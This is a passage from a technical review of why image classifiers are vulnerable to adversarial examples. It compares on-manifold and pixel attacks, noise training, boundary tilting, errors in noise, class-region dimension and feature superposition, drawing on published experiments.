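The experiments on missing rows and cells used natural or random changes and did not search for the most damaging one. They measured average accuracy, not how often attacks succeed. A network could do well on average in every cell and still have an adversarial example close to most images. Zaidi and colleagues similarly note that it is hard to tell when a small change in neurons' activity is harmless, and give adversarial perturbations as an example.

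The results suggest that if a network is less invariant on labels with few varied images, an attacker who moves the camera or changes the light should find errors on those labels sooner. Testing this prediction would require comparing the success rates of attacks like those of Alcorn and colleagues label by label.

Poor transfer between labels cannot be the main cause of errors from small pixel perturbations. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in every class, yet such perturbations fooled Ilyas and colleagues' ordinary network on almost every image.

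The evidence is mixed on whether invariance to viewpoint brings resistance to pixel attacks. The invariances learned in the matching task were so specific that they give little reason to expect it. But *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reports that training on pictures that were elastically distorted or partly hidden also made networks more robust to attacks. Adversarial training, however, did not protect against those natural changes on datasets with finely divided classes. In Ho and colleagues' drone experiment, training against pixel attacks likewise did not help with changes of pose. The gain in robustness to attacks from training on natural changes is the more surprising result, and it might shrink under stronger attacks, as it did for the robust training set of Ilyas and colleagues.

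Resistance to attacks can carry over to new labels. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) transfers it from a network trained adversarially on one task to a new task, without further adversarial training. The paper reports that when the new task has little data, this can give better robustness and better ordinary accuracy than adversarial training on the new task. This transfer is the closest adversarial counterpart to leaving out a whole row. The result suggests that a network's resistance depends partly on general features it can reuse for other labels, and not only on where it places the boundaries between its training labels.

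## Perturbations that leave the set of possible images

A small pixel perturbation may turn a photograph into a picture that no camera could take, and this may correspond to neither a change of label nor a change of viewing conditions. In that case, neither better labels nor more photographs would have taught the network what to do with the picture. If this explains adversarial examples, attacks should succeed mainly by leaving the image manifold, and should find few errors when restricted to it.

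### A toy case with inputs that never vary

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The first input equals $y$, and the other 10,000 inputs are zero in every example, like the blank background of a handwritten digit. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and returns the sign of the total. During training, the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so the weights on the blank inputs keep their random starting values. Suppose these values are all $0.01$ or $-0.01$, and training stops when the weight on the first input is 1.

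This classifier correctly classifies every example that can occur. But if an attacker moves each blank input by 0.01 in the most damaging direction, the total changes by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$, and any larger move reverses the answer. Random changes of the same size typically shift the total by only 0.01.

The classifier has learned the right difference between the labels, and the problem contains no viewing conditions. It errs because nothing in training made it ignore inputs that never varied. Penalising large weights, or adding noise to the blank inputs during training, would correct the error. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves a similar result for two-layer networks. When images have many more pixels than the data have dimensions, accuracy on ordinary data does not suffer, but the network becomes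 more vulnerable to perturbations that leave the manifold.

### Searching on the manifold

To stay on the manifold, an attacker needs a generator $G$, which turns a list of numbers $z$ (the latent code) into an image. The attacker changes the code instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta,\, G(z+\zeta),\, y\big).$$

Every image this search tries is one that $G$ can produce. An ordinary attack adds $\delta$ to the pixels and has no such restriction.

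Moving along the manifold can also change what the picture shows, for example by turning a 5 into a 6. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore count an altered image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable under the true data distribution. They object to the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues because it uses a shift of twice the mean, which makes the other label more probable.

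Their *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* gives a reason to expect ordinary attacks to leave the manifold. Suppose a well-trained network has the same loss, close to zero, on every possible image near $x$. Moving from $x$ to another possible image $x'$ then leaves the loss unchanged, so for nearby images

$$\nabla_x L \cdot (x' - x) \approx 0.$$

If the loss is constant over the possible images near $x$, its gradient has no component along the manifold of those images, so an attack that follows the gradient moves perpendicular to the manifold. This does not hold where the network makes errors on possible images near $x$, because the loss varies there.

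### Letters from a known generator

Stutz and colleagues tested this on FONTS, a dataset they built so that they would know its manifold exactly. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each one, with rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction. This gave 960,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels. The letter is the label, the font corresponds to the particular object, and the six numbers that describe the transformation are viewing conditions.

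For each adversarial example from a pixel attack, Stutz and colleagues searched for the closest image that the generator could produce with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold of possible images at nearly a right angle. They got the same result for handwritten digits, where they approximated the manifold using the 50 most similar images.

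The measured right angles show that pixel attacks do not follow the manifold, but not that they have to leave it to succeed. Even a random perturbation would be nearly at a right angle to the manifold. With 784 pixels and six transformation parameters, it would end up about 99.6% of its own length away from it, and with 50 neighbouring images, about 97%.

An attack restricted to the manifold gives a more direct answer to that question. On FONTS, this attack changed only the transformation. It produced errors, but Stutz and colleagues found them much harder to obtain than errors from pixel attacks. Some of these errors may be excusable, since an H on its side looks much like an I with serifs.

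Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As test error fell, attacks that stayed on the manifold succeeded less often, but the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed. Training on more transformed letters therefore helped with unfamiliar transformations but not with pixel perturbations. However, the pixel attacks could change every pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, and they succeeded almost every time on one type of network, so a modest gain in robustness could have gone unnoticed. Stutz and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring the average perturbation needed for a successful attack on photographs of faces, which did not depend on test error either.

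For data without a known generator, they trained a VAE-GAN for each class. A VAE-GAN compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, while a second network pushes the results to look real. Attacks on the codes made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. The VAE-GANs also produced some misshapen letters and unconvincing faces, so some of the adversarial examples were not on the true manifold.

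Adversarial training on the manifold uses the hardest images the generator can produce near each training image. On FONTS it lowered test error considerably, especially with few training images, and the learned generator worked nearly as well as the true one. The benefit was smaller on handwritten digits and largely disappeared on pictures of clothing, which were harder to generate. Stutz and colleagues recovered the benefit by choosing the worst shifts, rotations and other transformations without a learned generator. Training on the manifold improved ordinary generalisation, but only training against pixel attacks made the networks clearly more robust to those attacks.

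### Why photographs resist the test

No generator for photographs is known to be correct. Lenses distort images in different ways and file compression leaves marks, so it is often unclear whether a slightly altered photograph is still a possible one. Researchers therefore use substitutes for such a generator. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses images heavily and reconstructs them. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) pulls attacks back towards the manifold by resizing images or storing them with fewer brightness levels, and argues that the parts of a perturbation that leave the manifold transfer poorly to other networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies a different set, the images that a network confidently assigns to a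 class, whether or not they could occur.

The answer can depend on what is used as a substitute for the set of possible images. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, used the directions in which CIFAR-10 photographs of the same class vary most. Attacks confined to the 500 directions of greatest variation, out of 3,072, reduced a network's accuracy from 92% to 12%, and attacks confined to the 500 of least variation reduced it to 22%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that attacks that stay on the manifold are more powerful. But changing a photograph slightly along a direction of high variation does not always produce a possible photograph. Attacks confined to directions in which photographs barely vary also fooled the network on most images, much as in the toy case.

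They also attacked the codes of learned generators. This left 3.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.4% for a pixel attack. On MNIST, the code attack left 10.7% and the pixel attack 3.9%. Neither comparison is very informative, because the limits on changes to the code and to the pixels are in different units.

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. They then replaced each photograph with the most similar picture that StyleGAN could produce, so all the resulting pictures lie exactly on a known manifold. These pictures vary in texture, pose and lighting. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on them.

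| Training | No attack | Pixel attack, up to 4/255 | Attack on the generator's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Against pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Against attacks on the code | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Against both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Adversarial training against either attack gave little protection against the other, so the two weaknesses are at least partly separate. The ImageNet figures in Xiao and colleagues' paper are almost identical to these, so they are not independent confirmation. Training against both attacks also improved accuracy under attacks not used in training, such as artificial fog.

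The ordinary network did almost as badly against attacks that stayed on the manifold as against attacks that left it. An attack therefore does not need to leave the manifold to succeed, at least against a network that misclassifies a quarter of its test images. StyleGAN may also be able to produce faint textures of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. However, the generator covered all ten classes at once, so an attack may have changed what a picture shows, and no program can check whether it did.

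### Curves that cross themselves

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used a task in which a program can check the label of every picture. The network sees a drawing of a curve and has to say whether the curve crosses itself. In the main version of their dataset, called Squiggles, the position at time $t$ is a sum of 300 waves:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{300} (a_i, b_i)\,\sin(\omega_i t + \phi_i).$$

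The 1,200 numbers in this formula are the latent code. A program computes 100 points along the curve, joins them with straight lines and checks whether the curve crosses itself. About 35% of the curves do. The program then rescales and centres the curve and draws it on a 60 by 60 pixel grid.

Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million curves, using each one once. It correctly classified 98.75% of new curves and 98.72% of curves from a different formula, so it had not merely learned quirks of the first formula. The task needs this much data. The same network reached only 89.35% with 32,758 training images and 97.95% with about 2 million.

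Some curves are harder than others because a tiny change would create or remove a crossing. To measure this, Kindermans and Staats changed each curve's code and recorded the smallest of nine step sizes that changed the program's label, which gives an upper limit on the distance to the true boundary between the labels. They chose the direction with a network trained on the other formula, so that the errors of the network under study would not affect the measurement. At the smallest step size, the true label changed for 6% of all curves and 53% of the curves that the network had misclassified, so most ordinary errors were on curves close to the true boundary.

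They then attacked the network by changing the code, recomputing the label after each attack. The most damaging of the nine sizes of change reduced accuracy to 94.8%. Larger changes did less damage because many of them added or removed a crossing and left a picture that was easier to classify. The curves the network still misclassified were closer to the true boundary than typical curves, and many look ambiguous to people.

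A better search might find more of these errors. The attack pushed each curve towards the other label, so it often moved the curve across the true boundary, where the network's new answer was correct. The 94.8% also comes from using the same perturbation size for every curve, although different curves may be most vulnerable at different sizes.

Pixel attacks were far more damaging. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.15 reduced accuracy to 12.86%. If spread evenly over 3,600 pixels, this change would alter each pixel by less than one 8-bit intensity level. The attack worked almost equally well on easy and difficult curves, so closeness to the true boundary cannot explain these errors.

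Part of each perturbation fell on meaningful parts of the curve, but the rest was a faint checkerboard across the picture. Pixels more than about ten pixels from a curve are exactly zero in every image, so the network could not have learned from the data to associate a checkerboard there with a crossing. The checkerboard resembles the toy case with blank inputs much more than a non-robust feature.

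An attack on a photograph may leave the manifold and exploit non-robust features at the same time. For example, a picture of a deer with faint dog texture may be impossible as a photograph, even though the texture occurs in real photographs of dogs. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that perturbations can contain such patterns, and that result holds whether or not the altered pictures are on the manifold.

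### Training with random noise

If the pixel attacks worked because the network had never seen inputs outside the set of possible images, training on noisy pictures should help. Kindermans and Staats added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. The remaining errors were about as close to the true boundary as ordinary errors.

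The noise had a typical total length of 4.8, or 32 times the length of the attack, but it was spread over 3,600 directions. Along any single direction its standard deviation was only 0.08. If a flat boundary lies 0.15 from a clean picture, noise pushes the picture across it with probability

$$\Phi(-0.15/0.08) \approx 0.03.$$

About 3% of that picture's noisy copies would then be on the wrong side of the boundary, so training would tend to move the boundary away from the picture. Training on 66 million noisy pictures would expose such a boundary, even though a test with only a few could easily miss it.

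Kindermans and Staats describe training with noise as inflating the manifold so that attacked pictures now lie inside it. They estimate that leaving the manifold explains 92% of the successful attacks. We would expect the same improvement if noise only made the network's function smoother, and their experiment does not distinguish the two explanations. They also split the perturbations against the noise-trained network into a part along the original manifold and a part away from it. Most of the effect still came from the part away from the manifold, even though the perturbations now concentrated on meaningful regions.

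The remedy became harder to apply at higher resolution. With pictures of 120 by 120 pixels, ordinary accuracy rose to 99.59% and the strongest attack on the code reduced it only to 98.62%, but pixel attacks did more damage than before. A noise-trained network had 96.5% accuracy under an attack of size 0.15 and 88.52% at size 0.30, which allows the same change per pixel as 0.15 did on the smaller pictures.

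### Why rendered objects gave much higher attack rates

When restricted to the manifold, the attack fooled the network on only about 4% of the curves that the network had classified correctly. Madan and colleagues fooled ResNet18 on 71% of their rendered objects by moving the camera within the range used in training. Each search tried only images that its generator could produce, but the two searches differed in almost every other way.

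| | Rendered objects | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name one of 11 categories | Say whether a curve crosses itself |
| Training images | 440,000 | 66 million |
| Accuracy before the attack | 75% | 98.75% |
| What the search changed | 10 camera settings | 1,200 curve parameters |
| Search method | Trial and error, up to 15 rounds | Gradient, 100 steps |
| True label during the search | Could not change | Could change, so a program checked it |
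| Attack rate | 71% | About 4% |

Ordinary accuracy may explain most of the difference. In the experiments with rendered objects, the chance of an error in four independent tries roughly matched the attack rates. For an accuracy of 98.75%, the same formula gives 4.9%, close to the 4% attack rate for curves. It also fits the larger curves fairly well, with 1.6% predicted and 1.0% observed. It fails for the ordinary network of Lin and colleagues, where it predicts 69% but the attack rate was over 99%. A gradient search through a powerful image generator evidently finds far more errors than a few random tries would.

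Highly accurate networks can also be vulnerable on the manifold. When Madan and colleagues used lists of random numbers, even highly accurate networks had attack rates near 100%. That search could run for longer and move anywhere within the training range, while the search over curves had to stay within a fixed distance of its starting point.

The amount of data mattered in both studies. When Madan and colleagues went from 20 numbers per input to 100, they needed almost 100 times as many training examples to get robust networks. For 500 numbers, 10 million examples were not enough. The curves have 1,200 parameters, but many combinations of waves draw nearly the same line, so the network probably had far fewer independent things to learn. Comparing attacks along the curve parameters on networks trained on 32,758, 2 million and 66 million curves, with the same task and search, would show how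 much the amount of data contributed.

The curves are also better evidence than the rendered objects for Madan and colleagues' theory that errors inside the training distribution lie near the true boundary. Kindermans and Staats could measure the distance to that boundary, and they found that both ordinary errors and errors from attacks on the code were close to it. The theory does not extend to their pixel attacks, which succeeded almost everywhere.

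None of this separates failures across labels from failures across viewing conditions. Each of the 1,200 parameters affects the shape of the curve, and the shape determines both the label and many features irrelevant to it. An error after a change to the code could therefore come from misjudging what a crossing is or from an unfamiliar arrangement of loops. FONTS comes closer to separating the two because its attack changed only the transformation, not the letter or font. Those transformations were within the training range, so new viewing conditions did not cause the errors it found.

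### Whether sensor noise is a viewing condition

In the equation $x = g(y, o, v, n)$, sensor noise $n$ is a separate variable from the viewing conditions $v$. Noise could reasonably count as a viewing condition, since it depends on the camera and the light and does not change the label. This choice affects how we classify most pixel attacks.

If noise counts as a viewing condition and can take any value, every pixel pattern is a possible photograph of the object, however improbable, and no attack leaves the set of possible images. The network trained on clean curves had never seen noise, so its errors under pixel attack would then count as failures to generalise across viewing conditions. Training with noise prevented most of these errors, as the viewing-condition hypothesis predicts when training views are more varied.

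This reading treats random noise and perturbations chosen to fool a network as the same condition, but they are very different. Random noise with the same total length as the attack on the curves would have a standard deviation of 0.0025 per pixel. To reproduce the attack by chance, its component in the attack's direction would have to be 60 standard deviations from zero, or 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Random noise of the attack's size also did much less harm than the attack to Kindermans and Staats's networks, which failed only on patterns chosen to fool them.

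It therefore makes more sense to count the strength of the noise, not its exact pattern, as a viewing condition. The pixel attacks on curves are then neither kind of failure, because they need no unfamiliar level of noise and largely exploit patterns that could not have predicted the label. Noisy pictures count as more varied views on this definition, so they should have made little difference to errors that came from neither failure. They reduced the errors anyway, which shows that variety can also remove errors that a change of viewing conditions did not cause, by smoothing the network's response around each picture.

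Photographs are harder for the broader reading to explain, because they already contain real sensor noise and networks trained on them are still easy to fool. Kindermans and Staats report that noise training was much less effective in earlier experiments by Gilmer and others on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They point to the larger number of pixels, the ambiguous labels and the shortage of data. Their own training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet's. They expect that networks trained on a larger and cleaner ImageNet would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

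## Explanations from the geometry of the network

If better data would not be enough to make networks robust, part of the cause may lie in how they turn pixels into an answer, regardless of the labels and photographs. Some theories of this kind compete with the two generalisation hypotheses, and others explain how a network comes to generalise poorly across labels or viewing conditions.

### Many small changes added together

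Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to networks being too linear. For a linear classifier, whose score is the total of its inputs multiplied by weights $w_i$, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging changes $\eta_i$ of at most $e$ per input. They move the score by

$$\max_{|\eta_i|\le e}\;\sum_i w_i\eta_i \;=\; e\sum_i |w_i| \;=\; e\,n\,m,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average absolute weight. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every input by one of 255 brightness steps can move the score by $590m$. If the weights all have the same absolute size, random changes of one step up or down typically move it by only $1.5m$, because they nearly cancel.

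Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are nearly linear because, to make training easier, designers choose components that behave linearly. As evidence, they show that the single step also works on deep networks. It raised one network's error rate on MNIST to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. It raised a similar network's error rate on CIFAR-10 to 87.15%.

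Training on random noise did not help on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel of the training images up or down at random by the same amount as the attack, and the error rate under attack was still 86.2%. Training on the attacked images lowered it to 17.9%. Noise training worked much better on the drawings of curves, possibly because the attack was smaller relative to the noise. The attack on the curves was less than two standard deviations of the noise in the direction of the attack, so noisy training pictures often reached that far, whereas the attack on MNIST was 28 standard deviations long.

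Linearity can only be part of the explanation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out that linearity does not explain why many small steps fool deep networks more often than one large step does. If the score were truly linear, many small steps would have no advantage over one large step.

The linear account gives viewing conditions no role. It is compatible with the label-level hypothesis, because tiny changes to the inputs add up to a large change in the sum whatever the weights respond to. In the toy problem with 100 noisy numbers, the weights reflected real evidence for the label, so the error was a label-level failure. In the problem with 10,000 blank inputs, the weights were left over from random initialisation, and the error was neither a label-level failure nor a failure to generalise across viewing conditions.

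### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the number of inputs. Enlarging a picture increases both the original score and the change an attacker can make to it, and their ratio stays the same. Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. A linear classifier had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took an $\ell_2$ change of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones. The large pictures have 51 times as many pixels, but the change per pixel, if spread evenly, is almost the same, at 0.155 compared with 0.16 for the small ones.

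However, enlarging a digit mostly repeats information already in the picture. In the toy problem with noisy numbers, adding inputs while keeping accuracy the same did reduce the necessary shift, because each input carried weaker independent evidence. More inputs therefore make a linear classifier more fragile in some problems but not in others.

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each picture is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half grey and then towards the other colour, which would change people's answers too.

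They conclude that linearity is not enough, and that the boundary must also lie close to the data. It can do so without causing errors on ordinary images if it tilts along a direction in which the images hardly vary. Take data with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, both normally distributed around zero. If a boundary through the centre makes an angle $\theta$ with the upright one, which separates the data by the first direction alone, then a point one unit out in that direction is $\cos\theta$ from the boundary. Tilting from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the classifier's answer for a share

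$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\arctan\big(0.001\tan\theta_2\big)-\arctan\big(0.001\tan\theta_1\big)\Big]$$

of the data, where 0.001 is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Going from 9 to 81 degrees brings the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16 units away from the point, yet changes only 0.2% of the answers. If the data did not vary at all in the second direction, no answer would change.

A classifier may tilt because the narrow direction helps to predict the label, in which case it gains accuracy but loses robustness, like the classifier of Ilyas and colleagues that gave ten times the weight to a narrow measurement. Tilting then explains how a label-level failure happens. But a classifier may also tilt along a direction that doesn't help to predict the label, because doing so fits accidents in its training data. Tanay and Griffin found that support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier,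 did this when regularisation was weak, and that proper regularisation avoided the strongest adversarial examples. Those errors come from a badly placed boundary, so this form of the theory is an alternative to both generalisation hypotheses.

Their mathematics and experiments cover only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt. This would explain why attacks on adversarially trained networks stay closer to the image manifold, but other changes in the network could have the same effect.

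### Errors in random noise

A nearly flat boundary also links adversarial examples to ordinary errors on noisy images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the nearest adversarial example is about as far away as we would expect from a network's error rate in noise.

As with the noisy drawings of curves, noise with standard deviation $s$ pushes an image at distance $d$ across a flat boundary with probability $p = \Phi(-d/s)$, however many pixels there are. Solving for the distance gives

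$$d = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $s = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise is much longer, about $s\sqrt{n}$, because every value adds to its length. This is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. On the larger image, a network that classifies 99% of noisy copies correctly at a distance of about 39 still makes an error on an image about 170 times closer. For the boundary to be 0.5 away, the error rate in the same noise would have to fall to about 3 in 10 million, and a test with a few thousand noisy copies would probably find no errors.

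Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. Most results were close to the formula's predictions. In one case, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at $s = 0.08$. The formula therefore predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. The formula applies to one boundary at a time, though. Another attack on the same photograph found a much closer error at 0.024, where the label changed to "indri", a kind of lemur.

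For noisy images, the argument holds whatever the shape of the boundary. A relative of the theorem about caps on a sphere implies that if a share $p$ of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an error. A flat boundary achieves the largest distance the theorem allows. The networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to this limit, so the only way to make them much more robust around noisy images was to reduce their error rate in noise. The theorem does not cover clean images, for which the argument still depends on boundaries being nearly flat.

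With this argument, the viewing-condition hypothesis can explain tiny perturbations. If the strength of sensor noise counts as a viewing condition, a network that errs in unfamiliar noise has failed to generalise across viewing conditions, and an adversarial example may be the nearest point of the same region of errors. But unfamiliarity cannot fully explain errors in noise. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy pictures, it classified 99.9% of them correctly but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same amount of noise. This gap resembles ordinary overfitting, and it may be one reason noise training protects networks for photographs less than it protected the network for curves.

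Robustness to noise and attacks also did not extend to some other viewing conditions. An adversarially trained network was 55% accurate on pictures with severely reduced contrast, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. It did worse in artificial fog too. Ford and colleagues found that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted small perturbations but was no more robust to noise, so the two kinds of robustness do not always occur together. The formula therefore links errors in noise to vulnerability to attacks in most networks, but either a label-level failure or a badly placed boundary could cause both.

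### Regions that fill the space of images

The accounts so far concern the boundary near a photograph. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a preprint of March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli instead study the set of all images to which a network assigns a given label, such as "cat", with a probability above 0.9. They find that this set extends in far more directions than photographs of cats do. If it reaches into almost every part of the space of images, any picture of a dog will be close to it.

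They sampled this region by starting from images of random pixels and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then estimated its dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The first method gives a dimension of 20 if the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the rest. The other method compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with the distance to its second nearest. The second neighbour is typically 3.5% further away in 20 dimensions, but only 0.14% further in 500. The neighbour method needs an enormous number of samples when the dimension is high, so its results are lower limits on the true dimension.

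| Model and images | Participation ratio, network's region | Participation ratio, photographs | Values per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | about 10 | 3,072 |
| CLIP, small images | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | 3,072 |
| CLIP, full-size images | over 135,000 | about 20 | 150,528 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | over 130,000 | about 20 | 150,528 |

For CLIP, a caption's region was the set of images that matched it above a chosen threshold. The region for a string of random letters was about as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise.

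Further measurements covered 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its regions had and the further a random image was from them. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Even in the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the regions had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of their smallest regions, with ratios from 80 to 140, the search turned random pixels into a recognisable horse, dog or deer.

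A simple model explains why dimension should matter. Take a random flat sheet with $d$ dimensions in a cube with $D$ dimensions and sides of length 1. To get from a random point to the sheet, one has to cross the other $D-d$ directions, each of which contributes 1/6 on average to the squared distance. If the sheet extends far enough, the total is

$$\frac{D-d}{6}.$$

For CIFAR-10 images, this gives a squared distance of 509 for a sheet with 20 dimensions and 2 for one with 3,060. When Salvatore and colleagues simulated ellipsoids of limited size, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, many times the size of a typical adversarial perturbation on CIFAR-10, so the model explains the trend but not how small the perturbations are.

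The sampling method may produce part of the correlation. Each search starts from random pixels, whose participation ratio is already close to the maximum of 3,072. If a slight change is enough to make a network confident, the samples remain almost random and their ratio stays high. A high measured dimension therefore partly reflects how easy the network is to fool. Nobody changed the dimension directly while keeping everything else the same, so adversarial training could shrink the regions and make networks robust through separate mechanisms.

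Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, do change the geometry directly, though they control distances rather than dimension. They train one layer at a time and add a penalty that keeps the distances between and within classes, measured in the layer's responses, near a chosen ratio. On MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the resulting networks withstood one-step attacks better than a conventionally trained network. A one-step attack can fail merely because the gradient has become uninformative, but Ford and colleagues found that defences which worked only for that reason gave no benefit in random noise. Ren and colleagues' networks also held up better in noise, though stronger attacks would still be a better test.

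Salvatore and colleagues present their account as a rival to the theory of non-robust features, arguing that if such features were the only cause, robust networks would ignore certain patterns but would not compress the whole region. The two theories may be compatible, because a network that relies on faint textures will also accept many meaningless images that contain them. The region's size could then result from a failure to generalise across labels. A failure to generalise across viewing conditions explains much less of it. Photographs of one class already vary in viewpoint and lighting, yet their participation ratio is only 10 or 20, so adding unfamiliar views would account for few of the thousands of extra dimensions.

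### Features that share dimensions

Networks may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples because of how they store features. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the activity of a layer. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most pictures, the network can store many more than 500 features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

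Let feature $i$ have strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, a vector of length 1, so that the layer's activity is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i.$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Suppose 100 of them each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05. A picture in which three are present at full strength shifts the reading by 0.15, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 shifts the reading by 0.5. The calculation is the same as in the linear account, with features inside the network in place of pixels.

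Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes fragility. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them in the same space, and an attack did more damage. The damage dropped temporarily when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement matters as well as the amount. In the reverse test, training the networks adversarially reduced superposition. Features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones.

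They could test only the second direction on a real image classifier, because nobody knows how to control superposition in one. They fitted sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, to ResNet18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders did better on the more robust networks, as they should if those networks have less superposition. But the result fits the theory of non-robust features equally well, because a network that had stopped using fragile features would also have fewer features to rebuild.

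Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task in which they could check the correct label after every attack. Each input gives evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network passes this evidence through a layer with fewer units than there are classes, where the directions that represent different classes can overlap. If they did not overlap, an attacker would have to add evidence for the wrong class or remove evidence for the correct one, and the correct label would soon change too. Overlap lets the attacker change the inputs for unrelated classes instead. The best attack changes each input in proportion to how far its class's direction points from the correct class towards the wrong one.

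Projected gradient descent found nearly the predicted perturbation. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the match was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This is weaker support than it seems, because the network is linear, and an attack that follows the gradient of a linear network must end up close to the best direction. The result on transfer is more informative. When separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, 5% of attacks on one also fooled another, and this rose to 98% as the arrangements became more alike. Networks trained on similar data tended to arrange classes in similar ways, so superposition can explain transfer without assuming that images contain patterns only machines use.

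Stevinson and colleagues also put narrow layers into vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other sets of photographs, and found that attacks had the structure they predicted. They say superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Nakkiran's network for black and white images supports the claim that it isn't necessary, since that network had only two classes to represent and became vulnerable by memorising wrong labels.

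Superposition is a more direct alternative to the label-level hypothesis than linearity is. Even if the network used only features that people also use, it would still err because it stores those features too close together. Gorton and Lewis use superposition to explain the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. In their view, the perturbations contain interfering mixtures of useful features, so a new network can learn from them.

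The two accounts also make opposite predictions about finer labels. More classes in a layer of the same width should increase interference and so make the network less robust, whereas feature averaging predicts that they make it more robust. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, finer labels improved robustness, but the network was a ResNet-50, whose last layer before the output has 2,048 units, plenty of room for 100 classes. Repeating the comparison with progressively narrower layers would show whether the benefit disappears. Neither account includes unfamiliar viewing conditions as a cause of the errors.

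### Networks that nobody has trained

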